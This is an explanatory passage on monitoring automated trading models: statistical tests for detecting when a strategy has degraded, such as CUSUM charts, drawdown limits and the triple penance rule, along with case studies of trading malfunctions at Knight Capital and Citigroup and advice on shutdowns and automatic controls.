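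Three years of daily returns aren't enough to estimate H reliably, and a fall in the model's true return during that period can look like persistence. Landolfi therefore suggests showing the limits for several values of H, such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. This is reasonable when a firm sets its limits before launch, but once a drawdown has begun, a supervisor who wants to keep the model can choose a value of H that puts the loss within the limit.

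### The triple penance rule

Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, ask when a firm should dismiss a portfolio manager who is losing money. Their starting point is the result that only 5% of skilled managers would fall below after *t* years. If average yearly profit is μ and volatility is σ, that result is

μt − 1.645σ√t

The line falls while the second term grows faster than the average profit, then rises. It reaches its lowest point after (1.645σ/2μ)² years and returns to zero after (1.645σ/μ)² years, so the climb back takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the Sharpe ratio.

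*Advances in Quantitative Meta-Strategies* (López de Prado, 2015) uses an example with the same average profit and volatility as the $100 million model. The line reaches its lowest point, a loss of $6.8 million, after 0.68 years and returns to zero after 2.7 years. At a ratio of 1.5, the lowest point is a loss of $4.5 million after 0.3 years, and the line returns to zero after 1.2 years.

The rule is easy to misread as a forecast. The line marks the cutoff for the worst 5% of results on each date, and few managers' results would follow it all the way. A healthy model that earns $10 million a year and has just lost $6.8 million takes 0.68 years on average to recover the money, which is the same time the fall took.

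The $6.8 million figure is also unsuitable as a drawdown limit, even though the slides label it a maximum drawdown. The calculation measures the loss from a starting date chosen in advance, whereas a drawdown starts from a peak, which is known only afterwards. A healthy model with a long history is more than $6.8 million below its peak about 26% of the time.

López de Prado proposes replacing a fixed loss limit with a deadline. For a loss of L after *t* years, the line that passes through this loss returns to zero at

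(t + L/μ)² ÷ t

If the $100 million model loses $5 million in its first six months, the deadline for recovering the loss is two years after launch. A small loss that lasts past the deadline is a warning, even if the model never hits a loss limit. But the formula also gives worse models more time. A loss of $10 million in six months would extend the deadline to four and a half years, so the supervisor still needs a limit on the size of the loss.

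Serial correlation changes both the rule and the number of managers a firm dismisses. The paper used monthly returns of hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013, according to CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments. These returns were serially correlated, and the recovery took as little as 1.6 times as long as the fall, instead of three times. CAIA considers this good news for managers in a drawdown, but the ratio alone doesn't show that they recover sooner, because serial correlation can also make the fall longer.

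Bailey and López de Prado calculate that ignoring serial correlation can understate potential losses by up to 70%. They estimate that some hedge funds may be dismissing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend. A fund that accepts dismissing 5% of its skilled managers by mistake might be dismissing over 15%.

This estimate comes from a statistical model, not a count of real dismissals, and an index of many funds may behave differently from a single manager or program. But the same arithmetic applies to automated models. If their returns persist, a loss limit set to stop one healthy model in 20 could stop three or more in 20.

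## How soon can a supervisor detect that a model has stopped working?

If the $100 million model's Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, a supervisor tracking its profits will take almost two and a half years on average to detect the drop, even with the best available chart. This assumes the firm accepts one false alarm every ten years. A firm that accepts more false alarms can detect the drop sooner, and evidence other than profit, such as the accuracy of the model's forecasts, can sometimes shorten the wait to a few months.

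### Why daily checks multiply false alarms

A conventional test with a 5% error rate has that rate only if the supervisor checks once, on a date fixed in advance. A supervisor who checks every day, and can act on any result, gives a healthy model many chances to fail the test. For a two-sided test on normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. With 100 checks on entirely separate data, it would be over 99%. The actual figure is lower because each day's cumulative profit is mostly carried over from the day before. A supervisor who keeps checking indefinitely will still get a false alarm eventually.

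The drawdown limits have this problem too, since Rej and colleagues designed theirs for a check on a single date. If the supervisor checks at every day's close, a healthy model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 first breaches the $15 million limit after about nine and a half years on average. The limit still works as an alarm if the supervisor expects about one false alarm a decade.

Some newer tests stay valid no matter how often the supervisor checks them. *Betting on Bets* (2026) explains the idea as a betting game. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets every month that the model isn't healthy, at odds that would be fair if it were. While the model is healthy, the sceptic's wealth isn't expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A supervisor who raises the alarm only at $20 can therefore check every day for decades and still have at most a 5% chance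 of a false alarm.

The drawback is slow detection. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) reports that tests of this type often become very conservative. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) also reports a loss of power, and proposes using the data so far to forecast what a fixed-length test will decide. For the $100 million model, a sceptic who bets on a Sharpe ratio of 0 needs about six years to turn $1 into $20 if the model was worthless from the start. If the model was healthy for its first three years, the sceptic has typically lost about 78 cents by the time it declines, and needs nine years from that date to reach $20.

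### How a CUSUM chart works

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids that extra wait by discarding old good results. It comes from industrial quality control, where it helps detect processes that have drifted slightly off target. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), contrasts it with charts that judge each observation separately. Those charts work well for large, sudden changes but are far too slow to detect that a model has stopped working. If a supervisor investigated only months more than three standard deviations below average (here, a loss of over $7.8 million), a model with a Sharpe ratio of 0 would trigger an investigation about once in 25 years.

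For each month, let *z* be the model's profit minus the $0.83 million it should earn on average, divided by the standard deviation of $2.89 million. The chart keeps a running score:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k)

It signals when the score exceeds a threshold, *h*. Bad months raise the score and good months lower it. Each month it also subtracts a reference value, *k*, so that a healthy model's score tends to fall back to zero. The best *k* is half the fall in the monthly Sharpe ratio that the supervisor wants to detect. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 is 0.289 per month, so *k* is 0.144 for a fall from 1 to 0.

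The supervisor can do the same calculation in dollars. Each month, they add $0.42 million to a running score and subtract the model's actual profit. The $0.42 million is halfway between the average monthly profits of a healthy model and a worthless one. If the score falls below zero, the supervisor resets it to zero.

| Month | Profit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 million | 0 |
| 2 | −$3.0 million | $3.4 million |
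| 3 | −$1.5 million | $5.3 million |
| 4 | $4.0 million | $1.8 million |
| 5 | −$2.5 million | $4.7 million |
| 6 | −$5.0 million | $10.1 million |

The model lost $6 million over the six months, but the score is higher than that because the reset discarded the first month's profit and a healthy model would have made money since.

When the chart signals, the last time the score was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the decline began. In Bourazas's worked example, the true change comes at the 11th sample and the chart signals at the 13th, but the estimate based on the last zero is the eighth. The quick detection is lucky, since a change of that size takes about 22 samples to detect on average.

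### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

The average run length is the average time before the chart signals. A supervisor wants it to be long when the model is healthy and short when it has degraded, but a higher threshold lengthens both. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) ÷ 2k², where b = h + 1.166

For a degraded model, the supervisor replaces *k* with *k* minus the size of the fall, which here changes 0.144 to −0.144. With monthly data and a fall from 1 to 0, the formula gives:

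| One false alarm every | Threshold *h* | Threshold in dollars | Average delay in detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8 | $8.1 million | 11 months |
| 5 years | 4.5 | $13.0 million | 20 months |
| 10 years | 6.1 | $17.5 million | 29 months |

So the losses in the six-month example would set off the most sensitive chart but neither of the others. (A function for the statistical software R, described in R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, calculates run lengths numerically for anyone who wants to check the approximation.)

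A cleverer chart won't improve much on these delays. Bourazas cites a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other chart detects a fall of the chosen size faster than a CUSUM with this reference value. Daily data hardly help either, for the reason that they don't help in measuring a Sharpe ratio. The delay depends mostly on how good the model was to begin with. With one false alarm every ten years, a fall to 0 takes this long to detect:

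| Sharpe ratio before the fall | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52 months |
| 1 | 29 months |
| 2 | 13 months |
| 3 | 8 months |

A plain drawdown limit does nearly as well, because a drawdown is a CUSUM without the monthly $0.42 million. That makes it the ideal chart for detecting a fall from 1 to −1. Checked daily, the $15 million limit takes about 30 months to catch a fall to 0, while a CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms would take between 28 and 29. A firm that already watches drawdowns therefore gains less from switching to a CUSUM than from knowing how often its limit will give a false alarm.

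### When the assumptions are wrong

The 29 months apply to a sudden and complete failure. If the Sharpe ratio falls only to 0.5, the same chart takes about 52 months to detect the change. Gradual decline is also slower to detect. If the ratio falls steadily from 1 to 0, the chart's score doesn't start to climb, on average, until the ratio drops below 0.5. Gradual decline may be the more realistic case. When Zhang tested a strategy based on Google's forecasting model TimesFM, its performance declined gradually, with no abrupt change when Google published either version of the model.

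A target that is too high causes the opposite problem, false alarms. The model discussed earlier had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in the backtest and 0.94 after correction. If the supervisor builds a ten-year chart around 1.5, it will signal about every four years even if the model has not got worse. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) suggests that this matters in practice. It compared strategies' simulated returns before launch with their live returns, both rescaled to 10% volatility. The average over twelve-month windows fell from 4.1% before launch to 1.0% after it, more than sampling noise could explain.

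Higher volatility can also cause false alarms. In one of Bourazas's examples, a chart averages 200 observations between false alarms, but only about 15 if the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same. The supervisor should therefore divide each month's profit by current volatility rather than a figure from calmer years. False alarms also become more frequent when successive observations are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the average falls from 200 observations to 38. Trading returns are rarely that strongly correlated, so the effect on a real model should be smaller. The standard remedy is to predict each result from the previous one and chart the prediction errors.

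### Twenty models at once

If the firm runs 20 healthy models, each on a chart that gives a false alarm once every ten years on average, it should expect two false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in any year is about 86%. If the models hold similar positions, the alarms will tend to cluster, which makes them look more convincing than they are.

Raising every threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Limiting false alarms to one a year across all 20 models requires a run length of 20 years for each model, which raises the detection delay from 29 months to 40. With a limit of one a decade, detection would take more than seven years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

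A firm with many models can learn fairly quickly that its new ones tend to disappoint, long before it can tell which ones have failed. The fall of 3.1 percentage points in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* would not be detectable in a single strategy whose return varies by 10 points a year by chance, but it would show clearly in one year's average return across about 80 independent strategies.

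### Forty months or forty years?

The best-known claim for the CUSUM in finance comes from Philips, Yashchin and Stein, in *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers* (2003). They say the CUSUM can detect in 40 months that a fund manager is only matching the benchmark, whereas people often claim that it takes 40 years to establish whether a fund outperforms.

Both figures are plausible, but they measure different things. Fund investors use the information ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but measures returns against a benchmark such as a share index. By the formula in the previous section, it takes about 39 years to show that a manager with an information ratio of 0.4 is better than 0, using a test with a 5% chance of passing a manager whose true ratio is 0 and an 80% chance of passing this one. A CUSUM designed to separate a ratio of 0.5 from −0.5 flags a manager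 with a ratio of 0 after 40 months on average, if the investor accepts a false alarm roughly every seven years on a manager who really achieves 0.5.

The CUSUM is faster partly because it is set to detect a wider gap and partly because it requires much weaker evidence. On the $100 million model, the ten-year chart signals when recent results are about six times as likely to have come from a worthless model as from a healthy one. The sceptic in the betting game had to wait for a factor of 20. A factor of six is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show that the model has failed.

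### How many alarms are real?

The share of alarms that are false depends on how often models fail. If a model degrades about once every ten years and its chart gives one false alarm every ten years, about half of the alarms will be false. If it degrades once every 20 years, about two-thirds will be. Nobody knows a model's true failure rate, though some strategies are clearly more fragile than others. Alexander and Fabozzi (2026), in *Measuring Strategy-Decay Risk*, propose judging fragility by how efficiently a strategy performed in its worst market regime, a measure they call Minimum Regime Performance. This might help a supervisor decide which alarms to take more seriously, but it can't show that a strategy has failed.

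Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) tested a CUSUM on real share funds, using data from 1993 to 2020. It applied the chart to managers with above-median records. In the three years after a signal, 52.8% of the flagged managers failed to improve, so an investor who dismissed all of them would have been right only slightly more than half the time.

The firm then checked whether each flagged manager had beaten a small group of funds with a similar style, whether that group had done well over the long run, and whether the whole group had lagged other funds during the bad period. Of the managers who passed all three checks, 62.1% recovered. Using these checks to decide whom to keep raised the accuracy of the decisions to 59.5%.

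This is a modest improvement, and no independent party has tested the method. A manager can also recover by luck, so failing to improve isn't quite the same as having lost skill. The firm's threshold limits only the chance that an alarm is showing on a given date, and the chance of an alarm at some point in a manager's career is higher. Still, comparison with similar funds is also useful for trading models, as the losses of summer 2025 showed.

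### Choosing a threshold

Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, argue that the choice should depend on what each mistake costs. They write about selecting managers and strategies, where an investor might consider hiring a bad manager five times as costly as missing a good one. They find that a popular test guards so strictly against the first mistake that investors using it can conclude that no fund has any skill when a significant fraction do.

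The supervisor of a live model can err by reacting to a false alarm or by detecting a real failure late. Suppose the $100 million model degrades about once in 20 years, and each month of delay in detecting this costs $0.83 million because the capital could earn that elsewhere. The table compares a firm that shuts the model down for six months after every alarm, which costs $5 million if the model was healthy, with one that first spends $200,000 on a review.

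| One false alarm every | Yearly cost if an alarm means a shutdown | Yearly cost if an alarm means a review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $3.0 million | $0.6 million |
| 5 years | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| 10 years | $1.7 million | $1.2 million |
| 20 years | $1.9 million | $1.7 million |

If the firm shuts the model down at every alarm, it should wait for fairly strong evidence, but if it starts with a review, it should choose the most sensitive of the four charts. The right-hand column is optimistic because it is based on the review always being right, and a review that only looks at the same profit figures again won't be.

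### Rules for replacing a manager

Many firms use a simpler rule and dismiss a manager who has lost a set amount. *Drawdowns* (van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) tested such rules by simulating good managers with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and bad ones with a ratio of 0. Both kinds had a volatility of 10% and independent, normally distributed monthly returns.

The simplest version has equal numbers of good and bad managers and a single decision, after ten years, on whether to keep each one. *Strategic Risk Management* (2021), a book that includes this work, gives the error rates for three rules, with cutoffs set so that each rule dismisses the same share of managers. In each cell, the first figure is the share of good managers dismissed and the second is the share of bad managers kept.

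| Share dismissed | Total return | Drawdown at year ten | Largest drawdown in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% / 80% | 1% / 81% | 1% / 82% |
| 30% | 7% / 47% | 10% / 49% | 10% / 51% |
| 50% | 22% / 21% | 29% / 28% | 29% / 26% |

Total return is the more accurate test in this version because skill never changes, so every month is equally informative, and a drawdown leaves out many of them. But even total return misclassifies more than a fifth of managers after a decade. Distinguishing a Sharpe ratio of 1 from 0 would be easier, with an error rate of about 6% in each direction.

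The result changes in a version where managers can lose their skill. All of them start out good, and each month 0.5% of the good managers turn bad, so about 45% have turned bad after ten years. If the investor makes a single decision, drawdown and total return now do about equally well. If the investor checks every month, the drawdown rule gives a higher average Sharpe ratio for the same number of replacements. Total return is slow to reveal the loss of skill because profits from the good years offset the recent losses, while drawdown measures only the loss since the latest peak.

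Managers also become more likely to hit a fixed limit the longer they stay. In simulations, 43% of good managers fall at least 20% below a peak over ten years, or 55% if the simulation uses blocks of actual US share returns. Van Hemert and colleagues therefore suggest a limit that grows with the square root of time after the first year, so a 10% limit in year one becomes 20% in year four. This gave better results than a fixed limit for the same number of replacements. But they tested it on managers whose skill never changed, and a limit that loosens over time seems a poor fit for a model that is likely to become less effective.

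Another test halved a manager's risk after a drawdown and restored it once the manager had won back half of the loss. The average Sharpe ratio rose slightly but returns fell, because some of the managers were still good and the bad ones earned nothing on average rather than losing money.

These results all come from simulations, with managers simpler than real ones. For the $100 million model, they support keeping both a drawdown limit and a record of total return, and giving the drawdown more weight if there is some reason to think the model has lost its edge.

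### Signals that arrive before the profits do

Profit is a slow signal that a model has stopped working because it combines the effects of every part of the trading process with those of the market. Measuring one part separately removes much of that noise.

**Forecast accuracy.** A model that ranks 500 shares makes 500 forecasts a day, and the information coefficient uses all of them. *AlphaAgent* (2025), a paper about finding trading signals with language models, tracked several older signals on the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares, and found that their coefficients fell from 0.022–0.036 to near zero over five years. If a working model averages 0.03 and the daily coefficient varies by about 0.10, a test with the same error rates as before needs about 69 trading days to tell 0.03 from 0, compared with six years for the test based on profit and a Sharpe ratio of 1.

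This works only for models that forecast many securities, because a program that trades a single future has few forecasts to average. The coefficient can also stay high because the model forecasts small companies' shares well but can't buy them in any quantity, or while rising costs consume the profit. If each forecast looks ten days ahead, the supervisor must wait ten days to score it, and forecasts made on neighbouring days cover mostly the same period, so detection would take longer than 69 days.

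**Live trades against simulated trades.** The firm can run the same version of the model on exactly the data the live model received, then compare the two sets of trades after removing any overrides. The profits from both sets rise and fall with the market, so the difference between them is much steadier than either. If that difference normally varies by $0.5 million a year and a fault costs $2.5 million a year, the comparison should reveal the fault in about three months, while detecting it from profit alone would take 99 years.

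When a supervisor compares live trading with a simulation of the same model, differences in the orders can show up on the first day. But the comparison won't reveal that a strategy has stopped working, because the strategy will lose money in the simulation too. It can also miss bad data if both versions read the same wrong price.

**Trading costs against forecast.** The $100 million model trades $20 million a day at an expected cost of 0.05%. If it sends 200 orders a day and the cost of each varies by 0.5%, an increase to 0.10% would be clear within about three days. In practice it takes longer, because orders sent on the same day are exposed to the same market moves. A rise might mean that other firms are competing for the same trades, that the market is less liquid, or that the execution program has a fault. Low costs can also hide a problem. If the model uses limit orders that often fail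 to trade, the filled orders may look cheap while the model misses the best opportunities, so the supervisor should count missed trades too.

**Input drift.** A model's input data can start to differ from the data its researchers used to build it. The supervisor can check for this before any trading results come in by comparing each input's average, spread and number of missing values with those from the backtest period. This is probably the quickest way to notice that a data supplier has changed its units or that part of a feed has stopped.

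Drift alone doesn't prove that the model has become less profitable, because profit depends on how the inputs relate to later returns. If prices become twice as volatile, the typical gap between a share's price and the momentum model's 60-minute average roughly doubles. This will set off a drift alarm, but the model may predict just as well as before. It is more dangerous when the profit disappears while the inputs still look normal, which can happen if competitors start buying the same shares a few seconds earlier. A supervisor who tests 200 inputs a day at the 5% level should also expect about ten alarms even when nothing is wrong with the model.

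Adding signals therefore brings back the problem of looking too often. Four independent checks at the 5% level give a false alarm almost 19% of the time. The supervisor gets more from the pattern they form together than from any single breach:

| Pattern of signals | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Live trades differ from simulated trades on the same data, whether or not the model is making money | Malfunction |
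| One input changes abruptly, while another supplier's data for the same item do not | Malfunction in the data |
| Costs rise, and the model trades more than the simulation does | Malfunction in the settings or the execution program |
| Costs rise, turnover is normal, and forecasts are as accurate as before | Lower liquidity or more competition; degradation if it lasts |
| Forecast accuracy falls towards zero across most securities for months, and live trades match simulated ones | Degradation |
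| Accuracy and profit fall together for a few weeks, and similar strategies also lose money | Probably crowding; too early to tell degradation from noise |
| Inputs drift, but accuracy and costs are normal | A change in market conditions, with no sign yet of degradation |
| The model loses money, but every other signal is normal and the CUSUM is below its threshold | Noise |
| The CUSUM signals, but every other signal is normal | A false alarm or a slow degradation; profit alone can't yet separate them |

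## When should the supervisor stop the model at once?

A supervisor can sometimes recognise a malfunction from a single order, whereas degradation may take years of results to recognise. If a model limited to orders of $250,000 produces one for $1 million, as in the earlier example, the supervisor can stop it without calculating any odds.

Any of these signs justifies stopping the $100 million model:

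| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Orders or positions outside the design limits | One position reaches $9 million instead of the usual $2 million |
| Stale or corrupt data | A share's price in the feed hasn't moved for 20 minutes, although the exchange shows it trading |
| Records that don't match the exchange's | The firm's system shows 3,000 shares bought, while the exchange reports 30,000 |
| Repeated executions | The model wanted 168 Google shares, has bought them and is still buying |
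| An unapproved version | The live code or settings differ from the ones the firm approved |

The explanation may be innocent, but the supervisor can find that out while the model is paused, since a day's pause costs little. If a fault such as a frozen price clearly affects only one share, excluding that share is enough. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the whole model has to stop.

Unapproved settings may be more common than expected. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London broker, traders there changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

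### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its collapse to a router, a program that split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight was updating the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, which had once switched on Power Peg.

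From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On the eighth server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending child orders indefinitely.

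The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing staff an error message that read "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who read them and knew that Power Peg was obsolete would have had good reason to investigate before the first trade.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large positions came from.

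Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a system, and one attempted repair made things worse. Undoing the latest change is usually sensible, and the new code was the obvious suspect, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag were still arriving, and these now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

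In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. It ended up with unwanted positions, $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others, and lost over $460 million on them. The following year, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

Nobody had to understand Power Peg to disconnect the router. If the loss grew at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. The attempted repair was also an untested change to a live system, which is a poor way to investigate a fault of unknown cause.

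Knight had a cheaper warning ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one desk kept using the test data on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million on its automatic quotes. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repeat of the problem without checking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

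### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion.

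The trader then checked one field on the screen. Its price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks among them. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode with one click. The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but it showed only that the system lacked the market data to calculate it. The trader also clicked "OK" on a final box that did show a total, about $196 billion.

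Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The remaining orders went to a slow-moving VWAP algorithm, which limited the damage. The algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled everything 14 minutes later. It worked as designed, but the order it received was wrong. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

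The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the same block would have cancelled every order. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% during market volatility in March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since, though a 5% limit would have suspended more of the orders.

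Even the New York limit was nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade. A limit that high stops absurd orders, but a trader who typed $580 million by mistake would still need another way to notice the error.

The human monitors did worse than the automatic controls. Because of scheduled leave, the team that normally monitored these orders handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the basket. That desk, which usually watched clients' orders, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none. As the market fell, it phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

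The trader found the mistake. At 9:07 a risk screen showed a fast-growing short position of $800 million, where the trader expected a long position of just over $1 billion. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and it disappeared at 9:10:30. When prices move suddenly, a supervisor can save several minutes by checking the firm's own orders before checking the news.

The FCA fined the broker £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* reports that the German regulator also fined Citigroup's European arm over a trader's input error that its monitoring, outsourced to London, failed to detect.

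### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Some malfunctions barely affect profit. A disciplinary panel of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange found that an automated system at the firm WH Trading had entered series of quotes in interest-rate futures with an ever wider gap between the buying and selling prices. These quotes sent distorted prices to the rest of the market. Wide quotes rarely lead to trades, so a supervisor who watched only profit could easily have missed them. FX News Group's *WH Trading to pay $30k fine for alleged CME rule violations* lists a first period of such quotes, ending in July 2024, and two later dates, 20 May and 2 July 2025. The firm neither admitted nor denied the violations. If the same fault caused all of these incidents, nobody had fully fixed it in the ten months before it returned.

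In February 2026, after an update, the cryptocurrency platform Moonwell, which lends against deposits, priced a token worth over $2,000 at about $1. Outside trading bots seized more than 1,000 of the tokens within minutes, causing an estimated $1.8 million in damage. AzerNEWS's *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026) reports that staff noticed quickly, but internal rules requiring special approval for urgent changes delayed them. A trading firm could make the same mistake. It makes more sense to require a second person's approval for restarting a system than for stopping it.

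### How to shut a model down

The supervisor first has to block new orders between the fault and the exchange. Pausing the part of the system that chooses trades would not have stopped Knight's losses, because the router was generating child orders from parent orders it had already received. A firm therefore needs to be able to stop orders at the last step before the exchange, or to arrange for its broker or the exchange to do it.

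Next, the supervisor cancels all unexecuted orders and confirms with the exchange that they have been cancelled. In May 2021, one of Citigroup's systems sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technical staff asked the trading desk for approval, cancelled the parent order and had stopped the flow by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the fault probably began about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

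The supervisor then works out what the firm owns, using the exchange's or broker's records in case the firm's own records are part of the fault. Someone should also save the logs and settings before anyone changes the code.

After stopping the model, the supervisor still has to deal with any unwanted positions. Suppose a fault makes the $100 million model buy $10 million of a share that trades $20 million a day and typically moves 2% a day. By the earlier rule of thumb for price impact, selling everything in one day would cost about $141,000. Selling $2 million a day for five days would cost about $63,000 if the price recovers overnight after each sale, but the value of the unsold shares would typically vary by about $220,000 before the last sale. Slower selling is therefore worth considering mainly when the position is too large for the market to absorb in a day or the firm can offset most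 of the risk.

Knight's positions were too large to sell without moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. It had probably bought many of its shares at prices its own orders had pushed up, so stopping the router still left it with a large loss.

Cancelling orders can also leave a hedge incomplete. If the $100 million model has bought $3 million of shares and the supervisor cancels the matching short sales, a 2% fall in the market costs the firm about $60,000. The supervisor can complete the short sales by hand, sell the new shares, or short an index future until someone has checked the portfolio.

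Citigroup suffered a loss of this kind in May 2018. A client wanted it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the two orders would have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. The monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for two million shares. It didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The purchase drove up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The desk didn't know that the orders belonged together, because the trader hadn't told it and the monitoring system didn't link them. Before repairing a rejected order, a supervisor has to find out whether it was meant to offset another.

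### Protections that must be automatic

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. At its average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. Citigroup's trader needed 11 minutes to notice the wrong basket and more than three to cancel it. No amount of attention closes a gap that wide, so some checks have to work without a person:

| Automatic check | What happened without an effective one |
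|---|---|
| Block any basket above a maximum total value | Citigroup sent $189 billion of erroneous orders to its algorithm |
| Stop all orders when total positions reach a limit | Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, long and short together |
| Compare child orders with the parent order | Knight kept trading after it had filled its customers' orders |
| Block duplicate orders | Citigroup sent more than a million orders for one share |
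| Reject implausible or outdated prices | Moonwell accepted a price of $1, and Knight quoted from test data |

The supervisor still has to know that these checks are switched on. Citigroup's system had a check for duplicate orders, but when the firm disabled some other checks it considered redundant in January 2021, a software bug switched this one off too, so the staff monitoring the algorithm received no alerts. A lack of alerts can mean that the model is healthy or that the control has failed. The only way to tell is to test the control regularly, for example by sending a deliberately oversized order in a test system set up like the live one.

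Tight limits also cause unnecessary stops when markets are volatile, which is presumably why Citigroup relaxed its price limit in 2020. Loosening a limit for a few weeks can be reasonable, but the change should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

### Over-trust, alert fatigue and lost skills

Most research on how people watch automated systems comes from aviation, industrial plants and hospitals. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers industrial control rooms and similar settings, describes how designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for rare failures. But people can't concentrate for much longer than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose their skills without regular practice. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because the system has typically just done something abnormal.

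Over-trust depends partly on what else the person is doing. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. People whose system was consistently reliable caught far fewer of the missed faults than people whose system alternated between good and poor performance. They did much better when watching the engines was their only task. Citigroup's covering desk was in the harder position because it was answering clients' questions about the falling market as the alerts arrived.

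Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that both experts and beginners over-trust automation and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome this. Adding another supervisor may not help much either, because the review found that teams, like individuals, tend to follow a faulty automated aid.

Frequent alerts cause a different problem, because supervisors get used to dismissing them. If a model's systems produce 20 alerts a day and only one a year matters, someone who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99.9% of the time. A 2006 review of hospital prescribing systems by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, which is part of why the habit forms.

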